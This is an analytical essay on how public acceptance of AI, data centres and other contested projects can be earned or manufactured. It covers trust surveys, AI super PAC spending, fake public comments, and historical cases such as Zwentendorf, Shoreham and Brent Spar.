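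Sociologists had already studied how people cope with systems too complex to check. A hospital patient, for example, relies on a medical authority to keep incompetent surgeons out rather than examining the surgeon's qualifications. Knowles and Richards think the public similarly trusts or distrusts "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules around AI and their enforcement. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they argue that this institution needs norms that people can see being enforced, authorities with enough power to enforce them, and signs, such as a credible certificate, that show the public what counts as trustworthy AI. They believe the public distrusts AI mainly because these three parts are underdeveloped.

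They propose technical documentation written for expert outside auditors, who would have the authority to remove harmful systems. They expect public explanations of how an AI system works to reduce trust by implying that each person has to check the system alone. In the housing case, the council should spend less effort on a leaflet about the algorithm and more on an auditor who can switch it off.

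Knowles and Richards offer no data of their own, and later evidence supports them only in part. In the largest comparison, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the survey, but a university team ran it independently. About 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, while only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. This is the gap Knowles and Richards describe, although the survey doesn't prove that better laws would close it.

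In the same survey, 54% were wary of trusting AI but 72% accepted its use, so at least 26% were both wary and accepting. This makes the Moffat-Zhang model hard to apply to AI, because in that model acceptance depends mainly on trust. Some people may accept AI because they see no way to avoid it, as Knowles and Richards would expect, while others may find it useful. Respondents had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society, much as the people near the Portuguese mine trusted the company's competence more than its integrity.

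The difference between emerging and advanced economies fits the institutional theory badly. People in emerging economies were more trusting of AI (57% against 39%) and more accepting of it (84% against 65%). Advanced economies generally have stronger regulators, so acceptance would probably be higher there if effective institutions were its main source.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. It uses provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including answers on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was a general belief that science and technology improve the world. It was the only one that ranked among the leading predictors in every country.

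Trust in institutions had mixed effects. After controlling for the other factors in the model, people with more confidence in government than their compatriots were sometimes less favourable to AI. But a broader measure of institutional legitimacy was associated with favourable views in two groups of countries, covering 20 of the 24 countries. The other four, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, were the group most favourable to AI, despite being the least optimistic about science. In that group, 65.7% of those who gave an opinion called AI good.

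Flanders and Nungsari suggest that institutions could affect opinion in two opposite ways. Some people may favour AI because they trust the authorities to control it, and others because they distrust the authorities and hope a machine will be fairer. A housing applicant who believes council staff take bribes might welcome the ranking software for that reason. The survey can't separate the two motives.

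Smaller studies in the review by Biały and colleagues are similarly divided. In Taiwan, people with more confidence in government and companies were more accepting of AI, as the institutional theory predicts. In the United Arab Emirates, students and members of the wider public who found AI more explainable tended to trust it more. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations reduce trust, but it doesn't conclusively refute it, because people can find a system explainable without having read an explanation.

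Certificates and labels are the most practical part of the proposal, but the findings on them conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. Wischnewski's team suggest that labels work best for systems people find moderately trustworthy and do little for those they strongly trust or distrust.

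*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) gives a reason to want independent certification even if it doesn't increase public trust. A company can quietly cut back its internal safety work when its priorities change, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. The market then can't distinguish a trustworthy system from one whose maker is only good at appearing responsible. On this argument, certification should make people's trust more accurate, which may mean lowering it.

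### What data-centre developers offered in 2026

Building a data centre is much more like mining, because it has a fixed site and identifiable neighbours. Verhulst and Chwalisz note in *Data Centers Need a Social License to Operate* that residents often see the promised jobs and investment as small compared with the water, power and land the data centre uses.

By August 2026, some of the largest technology companies had stopped securing data centre sites through quiet deals. According to PYMNTS's *Grassroots Backlash Forces Big Tech to Rewrite Data Center Playbook* (2026), which cites Wall Street Journal reporting, they had begun to meet residents in public and offer them jobs, money for local water systems and other benefits worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They had reason to, since a Gallup survey found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community.

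None of this shows that the offers increase public acceptance. The Gallup figure describes Americans in general, not residents who have received an offer. A fair test would survey residents about the project before and after an offer, and compare them with residents of similar towns that received none. The CSIRO experiment gives some reason to doubt that jobs will be enough, though the 2026 infrastructure study suggests that benefits may matter more for projects of this kind. Money for a water system may also have a different effect from money for a sports ground, because it can reduce the harm that residents object to.

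Public authorities have started to settle some of the disputed questions themselves. PYMNTS reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, voted in August to create a separate, higher electricity rate for data centres. A published rate applies to every data centre the authority supplies, whereas a promise to protect neighbours' bills depends on the developer keeping it. If confidence in governance matters as much for data centres as it does for mining, such a rule could do more for acceptance than a larger community fund, but its effect won't be known until residents have seen their bills.

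### What to do first, and how to tell that it is failing

These studies support a rough order of actions, though none of them tested that order. The housing council should first fix any harm the system causes, such as misreading disability claims, before it holds any meetings. In the mining models, damage lowers trust, and courtesy will not make up for a wrongly rejected application. Next, the council should appoint an outside auditor with the power to suspend the system, and publish the auditor's findings.

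The council should consult people while it can still change its plans, including whether to use the system at all. Australians judge procedural fairness partly by whether the industry will change what it does in response to their concerns, so the council should report which objections led to a change and explain why others did not. It should publicise the benefits only after that, and forecast them cautiously. CSIRO's *Social licence to operate* says that acceptance rises as the impacts people experience get closer to those they expected. A council that promises to halve waiting times but cuts them by a tenth may lose trust even though the service has improved.

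Good results on the usual measures can hide signs of failure. Between 2014 and 2024, Australians' agreement that the mining industry listens to communities rose from 3.8 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, but their agreement that they have opportunities to take part in decisions stayed at 4.1. Moffat and colleagues treat the rise as progress, and it may be. But if housing applicants began to describe the council as polite and attentive while still saying that they had no influence, the council would have improved how it treats applicants more than how it makes decisions.

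The council should also worry if the same complaint comes up at every meeting, or if people who distrust the system begin to distrust the auditor too. Attendance may fall because people are satisfied or because they have given up, so the council would have to ask them why they stopped coming.

Some neighbours of the coal seam gas industry in New South Wales had organised to resist it, and by 2017 the industry had reached a stalemate even though demand for gas was growing. Snashall and Genter (2017), in *Can a social licence to operate be regained once lost?*, blame a loss of trust and a process that people did not consider fair. They are consultants who diagnosed the failure afterwards, and people's doubts about the gas itself may have mattered as much. In the CSIRO experiment, Australians were less willing to accept coal seam gas than coal, iron ore or technology metals, even when the same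 fictitious company made them the same promises.

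## How to tell earned acceptance from manufactured acceptance

A company can earn acceptance by repairing harm and sharing decisions. It can sometimes create the appearance of acceptance more easily by hiding a fact, paying people to speak in its favor, or leaving the public no way to object. Its opponents can manufacture objections by similar methods.

### Whether a social licence gives communities power

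Some critics think the idea of a social licence encourages companies to settle for appearances. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, start from *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report that portrayed a mining industry distrusted by stakeholders and threatened by opposition groups. They argue that the social licence emerged as the industry's response to this opposition and a way to stay viable. A company that thinks in these terms sees the community as a risk to the project. Once the protests stop, the risk has fallen and the job looks finished, even if residents have no more say over the mine than before. Owen and Kemp also complain that the idea has given companies and communities no shared plan for developing mining areas.

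Defenders of social licence reply that the fault lies in how companies use the idea. Parsons and Luke (2021), in *Comparing reflexive and assertive approaches to social licence and social impact assessment*, studied proposals for coal and coal seam gas in New South Wales. They call an approach "assertive" if it uses data selectively to prove that a community approves, and "reflexive" if it is rigorous, transparent, impartial and fair to the people it consults. Vanclay agrees that the concept can empower communities when companies use it reflexively. Haines, Bice and colleagues (2022), in *Countering Corporate Power Through Social Control*, add that demands for a social licence can give communities a way to reject or change a company's operations.

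The term's defenders are right that residents can turn it against a company. But Parsons and Luke also conclude that reflexive approaches are more likely to prevail where independent professionals do the assessment and regulators are supportive. Much of the community's power therefore comes from those professionals and regulators. A company that adopts the vocabulary without them gives up very little, which is close to what Owen and Kemp feared.

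### Four tests

Persuasion by itself is not manufacture. A company may advertise, lobby and argue its own side without faking anything. Four questions help to separate open persuasion from manufactured acceptance:

1. Did people know the material facts, including who was behind the project?
2. Were the speakers real, and did the audience know who was paying them?
3. Could people refuse without a heavy penalty?
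4. Did their acceptance survive fuller information?

A fact is material if it could reasonably change someone's answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, 200 of them unsafe, acceptance lowered the probability of danger from 20% to about 14%. If developers hide the faults, people may object to only 40% of the unsafe systems, the same share as for the safe ones. They would then accept 120 unsafe systems and 480 safe ones. The probability of danger would still be 120 ÷ 600, or 20%, so acceptance would be no evidence of safety. If the developers of unsafe systems also worked harder to win over the public, and objections to those systems fell to 30%, acceptance would raise the probability of danger to about 23%. Concealment also damages legitimacy because people have not agreed to what was hidden from them, as when Louisiana communities offered a site for a "chemical facility" without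 being told it would be a uranium plant.

Fake speakers distort the evidence because a thousand letters written by one consultant contain at most one person's observations instead of many residents'. The consultant would probably have written them whether or not the system was safe. Invented residents also can't consent, so their letters can't make a deployment legitimate. Payment alone is less serious, since a tenants' association can pay a lawyer to speak for it without misleading anyone if the lawyer names the client.

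The chance to refuse matters because people who cannot say no will tolerate good and bad systems alike. If housing applicants lose their place in the queue when they complain, the council will hear few complaints, however often its system makes mistakes. Nor can it treat the applicants' silence as consent, since they may be keeping quiet to protect their place.

To apply the fourth test, the council could tell a random half of its survey sample what the first survey left out, such as how often the system misreads disability claims, and compare the two halves. If acceptance is about as high in the informed half, the missing fact made little difference, and the result regains some value as evidence. This may not restore legitimacy, since residents who would have agreed anyway can still object that the council deceived them. A leaflet from either a company or a campaigner could shift opinion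 through its choice of facts, so both sides should agree on the text, as they might for a citizens' assembly.

A product can pass all four tests and still be unsafe. Cigarettes would probably pass them today among informed adults, although addiction makes refusing them harder than it looks.

### The AI industry's election spending

Leading the Future is a US super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. It launched in August 2025 and opposes rules that it thinks would constrain AI innovation. Its first official filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $50.3 million received by the end of 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $12.5 million each. The committee paid out $11.0 million, including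 $10 million to other political committees.

Two larger totals, both $125 million, measure different things. NOTUS (2026), a news outlet, reports the network's own statement that it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money raised by nonprofit groups. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives $125 million as the amount that filings show came from the Brockmans, the venture capital firm and its founders. Koltai's figure probably counts some money twice, because the filing records the firm's gift and then attributes half of it to each founder, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the committee's receipts at $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, including $50 million from the two founders and $25 million from the Brockmans. Adding the firm's $50 million again to those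 two contributions gives exactly $125 million.

The other side also has money. Koltai reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants AI safety rules, has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against big money in politics, puts the total from AI companies and wealthy individuals at more than $180 million.

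Super PACs have to name their donors in public filings, but voters who see the advertisements rarely see the filings. Among the more than 300 online video campaigns Koltai examined, one advertisement in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while one in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both, through one affiliate aimed at Democrats and another aimed at Republicans. Groups funded by Public First Action ran the same kind of campaign. None of these advertisements mentioned AI, so a vote for one of the candidates can hardly count as acceptance of AI or as support for regulating it.

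Some of the spending is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Filings therefore name those companies but may not identify the consultants, pollsters and advertisers who did the work. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint in May that this broke disclosure rules, but the Federal Election Commission had too few members to act on it. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal.

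The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, comes closer to manufacturing acceptance. According to Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*, the group does not have to disclose its donors and runs "grassroots" campaigns that present the industry's agenda as having broad public backing. Some of the people it recruits may sincerely agree with that agenda, but the campaigns would fail the second test even if all of them did, because an official who hears from them cannot tell who paid to organise them.

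Election results are also poor evidence of what the public accepts. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost. Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's spending against him at $8.2 million, so if the two counts are comparable, most of the money in that race came from the side that favours tighter rules. In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First's network celebrated the result as a blow to the industry, but it is also weak evidence of public opinion on AI, because many voters had seen advertisements about other issues.

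A poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio is a rough version of the fourth test. About three quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC backed that candidate. A rival super PAC commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. Still, the result may explain why the advertisements don't mention AI.

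### Confidentiality agreements over data centres

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before sharing plans for a data centre. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, reported in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed them. Developers have good reasons for secrecy early on. A landowner who learns that Amazon wants a field will raise the price, and a competitor may try to secure the same power supply. These reasons are much weaker once the developer asks for permission to build, when residents need to know who will use the site and how much water and electricity it will take.

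In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted to sell land for a data-centre complex called Project Blue, while a confidentiality agreement kept officials from naming the company that would use it. Journalists at Arizona Luminaria then found Amazon Web Services named in a county document. Until then, residents could not check the company's record elsewhere, which might have told them something about the risks, or judge whether their representatives had struck a fair bargain.

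Secrecy also makes the third test harder to pass. A right to speak at a hearing does residents little good if the important facts come out after the vote. A reasonable compromise would let a confidentiality agreement cover early negotiations but require it to end when the developer files its application, early enough for residents to study the plans before officials decide.

Secrecy can also create opposition. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) lists secret deals alongside water and electricity costs among the reasons communities oppose data centres, and mentions a wave of campaigns to recall local officials. Someone who opposes a project because officials hid it has a strong complaint about legitimacy, but that complaint is much weaker evidence that the project is dangerous, unless the officials were hiding a danger.

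### False names and AI-written comments

American agencies usually invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and both sides of a dispute have faked them. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, and one college student submitted about 7.7 million against it under made-up names. Both did this without generative AI, which makes fake comments harder to spot because it can word each one differently.

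In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality regulator rejected rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a campaign had used CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, to generate them, and that some of the supposed authors told the agency they had not written to it. The agency contacted only a small sample, so the share of false comments is unknown. A company could use the same method to support a data centre, or an opponent could use it to block one.

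A resident who reads an AI-written letter, agrees with it and sends it is much like someone who signs a printed postcard. The letter is evidence of that person's opinion, but it adds little independent information about risk. If the resident never saw the letter, it is evidence of neither. An agency can check by contacting a random sample of the people named as senders. If 60 of 200 respondents deny sending a comment, roughly 30% of the comments are probably false, give or take about six points, provided that respondents resemble the people who didn't reply.

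AI-written arguments can also change what real people think. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants. Some read a language model's arguments for policies such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, while a control group read a neutral message. The AI-written arguments moved support by a few points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as arguments written by ordinary people.

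When opinion shifts by a few points on that scale, many people will have moved only from mild to slightly stronger support, so the shift is not the percentage who changed sides. The experiments also measured opinions soon after reading, without the counterarguments of a real campaign. They used older models, so they may understate what current ones can do. But when the target is an agency, the number of letters may matter more than how persuasive they are. A model no more persuasive than an ordinary resident can write 20,000 letters, and an official who counts them may conclude that 20,000 residents wrote in.

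### Applying the tests to opposition

Some people in the AI industry think opponents have manufactured the hostility to data centres. Merchant (2026), in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, reports that many in the industry began calling the movement a Chinese-funded "psy-op" after a poll found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre where they live. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, sees the accusation as a sign of denial.

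Covert foreign involvement is plausible because governments have used fake accounts to inflame other American disputes. But fake accounts can amplify a real grievance without creating it. To show that foreign actors organised the opposition, an accuser would need to trace money or accounts to them and show that their work changed many people's views.

Some of the opposition was also hard to fake. *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), an opinion piece sympathetic to the industry, reports that voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres by 86% to 14%, and that local governments in 40 states had adopted 127 bans. A secret ballot largely meets the second and third tests, since the voters are real and can vote either way without penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that they had the facts right.

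Domestic campaign groups do organise opposition, but they did not create the public's general concern about AI. Pew recorded a jump in that concern in 2023, about two years before the Public First network existed. An organised complaint can also be true. Greenpeace ran a professional campaign against dioxin from pulp mills, and dioxin is highly toxic. Residents who join a national group keep their right to object, although an official should not count the group's distant members as neighbours.

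The same opinion piece favours a milder explanation, that AI companies have failed to explain themselves. If so, opposition should shrink when people learn more. The AI Policy Institute's poll doesn't show this. Fewer voters wanted to ban local data centres when they could choose regulated ones, but that was because the pollsters had offered them a better option, without explaining AI any better. Merchant doubts that different messages would have helped much.

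Advocates of regulation have also studied which fears move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want policies that reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they advise advocates to emphasise everyday harms rather than extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations.

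Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. They found messages about jobs the most compelling, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk the least. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe. They admit that it might instead lead to shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, or a backlash from the industry.

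This strategy is more open than a campaign with hidden donors, since its advocates published it under their own names. Whether a campaign based on it passes the first test depends on what the campaign asks for. A parent who signs a petition for safety tests because of a chatbot's effect on children gets what the petition promised, even if the organisers worry more about extinction. Using the same fear to win support for a law that did little for children would be misleading.

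The advice is more troubling for anyone who uses public concern as evidence of danger. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that a tragic, widely reported suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they may be, but they still think vivid stories of real harms help raise the issue's profile, "regardless of how common they may be". If advocates follow this advice, concern about children could rise without any change in the risk to them. The extinction messages did poorly, but that isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely, because participants were choosing the most compelling message, not the most probable harm.

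## Approved projects that public opposition stopped

Public opposition, organised or not, has sometimes stopped projects that the authorities had already approved. Five of the best-known cases are two nuclear plants, a gas terminal, the sea disposal of an oil buoy, and a vaccine. The plants and the terminal never went into service, so there is little later evidence of how dangerous they would have been. Much more evidence exists for the buoy and the vaccine, and it suggests that opponents had overestimated the danger of both.

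### Zwentendorf

In 1969 Austria's conservative People's Party, which then governed alone, approved a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The plant was one of three in the national energy plan, according to the House of Austrian History's *1969–1978*. Construction began in 1972. *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, a history by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, reports that by June 1978 the plant was complete and had every permit it needed.

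Opposition had been growing since 1975. The House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* describes how small local groups started a public debate about the dangers of nuclear energy with marches, letters to newspapers and discussion evenings. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* reports up to half a million members in the main campaign group and a hunger strike outside parliament. Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government, the trade unions and industry all supported the plant. The People's Party, by then in parliamentary opposition, withdrew its support in 1977.

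Austria's parliament voted in July 1978 to put the Zwentendorf nuclear plant into service but left the final decision to a referendum on 5 November. Of nearly 3.2 million votes, 1,606,308 (50.47%) were against, a margin of about 30,000. In December parliament banned nuclear power. The owners gave up on the plant in 1985, after spending 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion), according to the plant's *After the referendum*.

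The result is very weak evidence of danger, because about 15,000 people changing their minds would have reversed it without changing anything about the reactor. Some voters may have been voting against Kreisky rather than judging the reactor, since the referendum took place a few months before a general election. A narrow majority was still enough for a democratic decision. PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for opening the plant was the money already spent, which was no better as evidence about safety, because the sum would have been just as large if the plant had been dangerous.

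Zwentendorf never ran, so it has no safety record. German reactors of the same design operated for decades without a major accident, which is some evidence that it would have been safe. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 turned Austrians more firmly against nuclear power, but that reactor was a very different Soviet design, so the disaster is poor evidence about Zwentendorf.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. During construction, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require much more emergency planning. According to the NRC's *Director's Findings Regarding Shoreham Emergency Preparedness* (1990), the commission had to find "reasonable assurance" that the plant could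 run without endangering the public, and that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in an emergency, before it could issue a full-power licence.

Protecting people near the plant would normally depend on local police and other public services, but Suffolk County refused to take part. In February 1983 the county asked the federal licensing board to end the proceedings, a request that LILCO (1983) opposed in a legal brief. New York State and the town of Southampton also withdrew their support. All three argued that people could not safely leave the area after an accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*.

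LILCO wrote its own evacuation plan, and in late 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let utilities do so. The company then had to explain how a plan could work when the governor and the county refused to cooperate. It argued that "realism" required the licensing board to assume they would help in a real accident, despite their threats not to. The board agreed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant* reports, and the NRC approved full-power operation in April 1989.

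By then LILCO had agreed to give up the plant. Under a tentative settlement with the state in May 1988, Shoreham would not run above its test level even if the NRC licensed it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). In June 1989, LILCO's shareholders approved the final deal, which transferred the plant to the state for $1 in exchange for ten years of annual electricity rate increases. The reactor had reached 5% of full power in tests and never operated commercially. It closed because the state negotiated a price, and the regulator never found it unsafe. Long Island's electricity customers paid much of the cost.

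The evacuation objection was partly a factual claim. The main roads off Long Island lead west through New York City, and local officials were well placed to judge how quickly people could get out. Their objection therefore deserves more weight as evidence than a general fear of radiation. But their refusal to cooperate probably also increased the danger, because police who had never rehearsed an evacuation would have managed it worse, even if they all turned up as the licensing board expected. The risk of running Shoreham therefore depended partly on whether the local authorities accepted the plant, so an engineer could not have measured that risk without taking their acceptance into account.

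Nobody ever had to evacuate the area, so neither side's prediction met a real test.

### Oxnard

In the 1970s a gas company wanted to build a terminal for liquefied natural gas at Oxnard, on the California coast. Natural gas is cooled until it becomes liquid so that ships can carry it. If a large amount spills, it evaporates and can form a flammable cloud that drifts over nearby homes.

*The Role of Risk Assessment in Facility Siting* (Lathrop, 1980) describes three assessments of the danger. The gas company's consultants and the staff of the Federal Power Commission both found the risk extremely low or negligible. The city of Oxnard then commissioned its own study, which combined assumptions and results from those two assessments with work by the US Coast Guard. It estimated about 5.7 deaths a year, some 380 times the gas company's figure, which was therefore about one death every 67 years.

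The city's study also described several worst cases, including a cloud of gas covering up to 70,000 people, but did not estimate how likely they were. These scenarios had more political influence than the estimate of 5.7 deaths. William Ahern, who took part in the siting process, recalled that they "electrified opposition to the terminal". A legislative staffer told Lathrop that California could not allow a site that could kill 40,000 people.

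If every expected death came from a single kind of accident that killed 40,000 people, the gas company's estimate would imply one such accident every 2.7 million years, and the city's would imply one every 7,000 years. A legislator could reasonably be relaxed about the first figure and alarmed by the second, but had no obvious way to choose between them. Experts also disagreed widely about the physics, with estimates of how far a flammable cloud could travel ranging from 1 mile to 50.

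In September 1977 the legislature passed a law that kept terminals away from populated areas. It allowed no more than 10 people per square mile within one mile of a site and 60 within four miles. These limits excluded Oxnard, which the federal agency approved three months later. Lathrop thinks the law might have passed even without the worst cases.

Lathrop partly defends the legislators' refusal to rely on probabilities. They might have doubted that analysts could estimate the chance of a rare accident, or cared about people's dread of living near a possible catastrophe. But anyone can make a project look unacceptable by imagining a bad enough accident, and Lathrop notes that the worst case depends on the analyst's imagination and motives. Avoiding every possible disaster also has drawbacks. Ahern believed that the population limits almost certainly excluded better sites, and in October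 1980 California had still not approved a terminal anywhere.

Fairness was also an issue, because Oxnard's residents would have borne the risk of an explosion while all of California used the gas. If the state burned dirtier fuels instead, air pollution would spread the harm more evenly. The harm would also be harder to see, since nobody can attribute a particular death to a small increase in pollution. Stopping the terminal may therefore have caused deaths for which no opponent would be held responsible, although Lathrop does not estimate how many.

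### Brent Spar

Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar buoy followed three years of study. The government announced its approval in February 1995, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Brent Field Spar to Be Abandoned in U.K. Deep Water* (1995). A minister told Parliament that the Scottish Office had issued a licence for disposal at sea and an authorisation under the law on radioactive substances (Hansard, *HC Deb 09 May 1995 vol 259 c398W*, 1995). The buoy was to be sunk in more than 2,000 metres of water, and in another answer a minister predicted no hazard there to the environment or to fishermen (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 June 1995 vol 261 cc213-4W*, 1995).

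Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy that spring. In a poll commissioned by Greenpeace and published on 1 June, 74% of Germans were willing to boycott Shell's petrol stations over the plan, according to Greenpeace's chronology of the campaign (2015). Chancellor Helmut Kohl also opposed the plan. On 20 June Shell gave in and promised to dispose of the buoy on land (DW, *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On*, 2005).

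The day before, Greenpeace had written to the board of Shell UK, greatly overestimating the oil still in the buoy. Activists had mistakenly taken a sample from an inlet instead of from inside a tank, and they could not reach two other tanks because oily sludge had blocked the vents. Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, apologised to Shell in September, in a letter that Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995) quotes. Shell had also made a much smaller mistake by not allowing for oil that moved from the tanks into the pipes above them.

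| Source of the estimate | Tonnes of oil |
|---|---|
| Shell, before the dispute | 53 |
| Greenpeace, June 1995 | About 5,500 |
| Independent inventory, October 1995 | 75 to 100 |
| Amount found during dismantling | 150 |

Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian safety and inspection body, carried out the independent inventory. Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995) reports that DNV also found no sign of the toxic waste that a witness, with Greenpeace's support, had sworn was hidden on board. The final figure of 150 comes from MarineLink. Greenpeace's estimate was about 37 times that figure, and Shell's was about a third of it.

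The false estimate probably did not cause most of the opposition, since the boycott poll came out almost three weeks before the letter. Greenpeace also had an objection that did not depend on the amount of oil. According to the encyclopedia entry *Brent Spar*, the protesters argued that disposal at sea was wrong on principle. That objection applied to 53 tonnes as much as to 5,500, so the corrected inventory gave them no reason to drop it.

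Several scientists agreed with Shell about the danger. In Times Higher Education's *Water and troubled oil*, the deep-sea biologist Tony Rice argued that sinking the buoy would have a negligible effect on the deep ocean and that bringing it ashore could pollute the shallow North Sea. *Sound bites, science and the Brent Spar* describes deep-sea biologists who wrote to newspapers to say that a one-off sinking might not be the catastrophe Greenpeace suggested. According to the encyclopedia entry, dismantling the buoy exposed workers and the nearby coast to up to six times as much risk as sinking it would have.

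A government scientist had warned in 1993 that the water in the tanks would need diluting at least 100,000 times to be acceptably safe. But the Ministry of Agriculture told The Independent that its scientists had been worried about a different plan, to sink the buoy in the shallower water of Shell's oilfield.

The approval process had faults. A scientific group under John Shepherd, director of the Southampton Oceanography Centre, later found that officials and their consultants had not fully understood how important the deep ocean was to the case. Times Higher Education reports that the officials and consultants paid little attention to storms and currents on the sea floor, and that much of the documentation was classified, so other scientists could not check it. The government could therefore have been right about the danger even though its decision process was poor.

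Contractors eventually cut the buoy into rings and used them as the base of a quay in Norway. MarineLink reports that the work took 330,000 hours and caused no injuries and no pollution at sea. This is some evidence that the option Shell's critics preferred was safe, but one safe job does not disprove the higher estimate of its risk. Shell still maintains in its *Brent Spar Dossier* that it had the support of independent scientists but "did not win public acceptance".

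### LYMErix

Ticks transmit Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that antibiotics usually cure but that can cause arthritis and nerve damage. On 21 December 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed LYMErix, the first vaccine against the disease. In a trial of 10,936 people, the vaccine prevented 78% of cases after three doses, and vaccinated people did not develop arthritis significantly more often than those who received a placebo, according to the CDC's *Availability of Lyme Disease Vaccine*.

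The approval was hesitant. *The Rise and Fall of the Lyme Disease Vaccines* (Aronowitz, 2012) quotes the chair of the FDA's advisory panel as saying that the members had voted with "such ambivalence and a stack of provisos". One of their worries was that the vaccine might cause arthritis. It contained a protein from the Lyme bacterium, part of which resembled a human protein. In theory, the immune response to the bacterial protein might also target the human one in people with certain genes, and attack their joints. The evidence came from 11 patients who already had Lyme arthritis, and the similar parts of the two proteins matched at six of nine positions. Allen Steere, who led the vaccine trial, had also helped propose the theory.

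Patients began to report joint problems, and some sued the manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham. By July 2000 the government's reporting system had received 905 reports of health problems after about 1.4 million doses. *Adverse event reports following vaccination for Lyme disease* (Lathrop, Ball and colleagues, 2002) found that 59 of the reports were coded as arthritis, and it found no unexpected pattern apart from allergic reactions.

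Nagra, Biddle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons Unlearned* that more than 2,000 people in a population of that size would have developed arthritis anyway. But reporting was voluntary, which makes the comparison less reassuring. If people reported only 3% of cases, 59 reports would represent about 2,000 cases, roughly as many as expected without the vaccine. The trial also could not rule out a rare harm. Only 5,469 people in it received the vaccine, so an injury that affected one person in 10,000 would more likely than not have affected none of them.

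Better evidence came from a 2009 study that compared people who had developed arthritis after the vaccine with three other groups. The genes implicated in the theory were no more common among the vaccinated patients. This is strong evidence against the proposed mechanism, but it does not rule out other ways a vaccine might cause joint pain. Dattwyler and Gomes-Solecki (2022) found in *The year that shaped the outcome of the OspA vaccine* that there was still no evidence of the feared immune reaction almost twenty years after the vaccine left the market.

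SmithKline Beecham's conduct gave people a separate reason for distrust. At an FDA hearing in 2001, a patient advocate testified that people in the trial had signed a form describing the theoretical risk of arthritis, but the product label did not mention it. She said she would not have taken the vaccine if she had known. The company had left the warning out because the trial found no increase in arthritis. That may have been medically sensible, but it left ordinary patients without information that the trial volunteers had. The patients' acceptance was therefore doubtful by the test of whether people knew the material facts, even if the vaccine was harmless.

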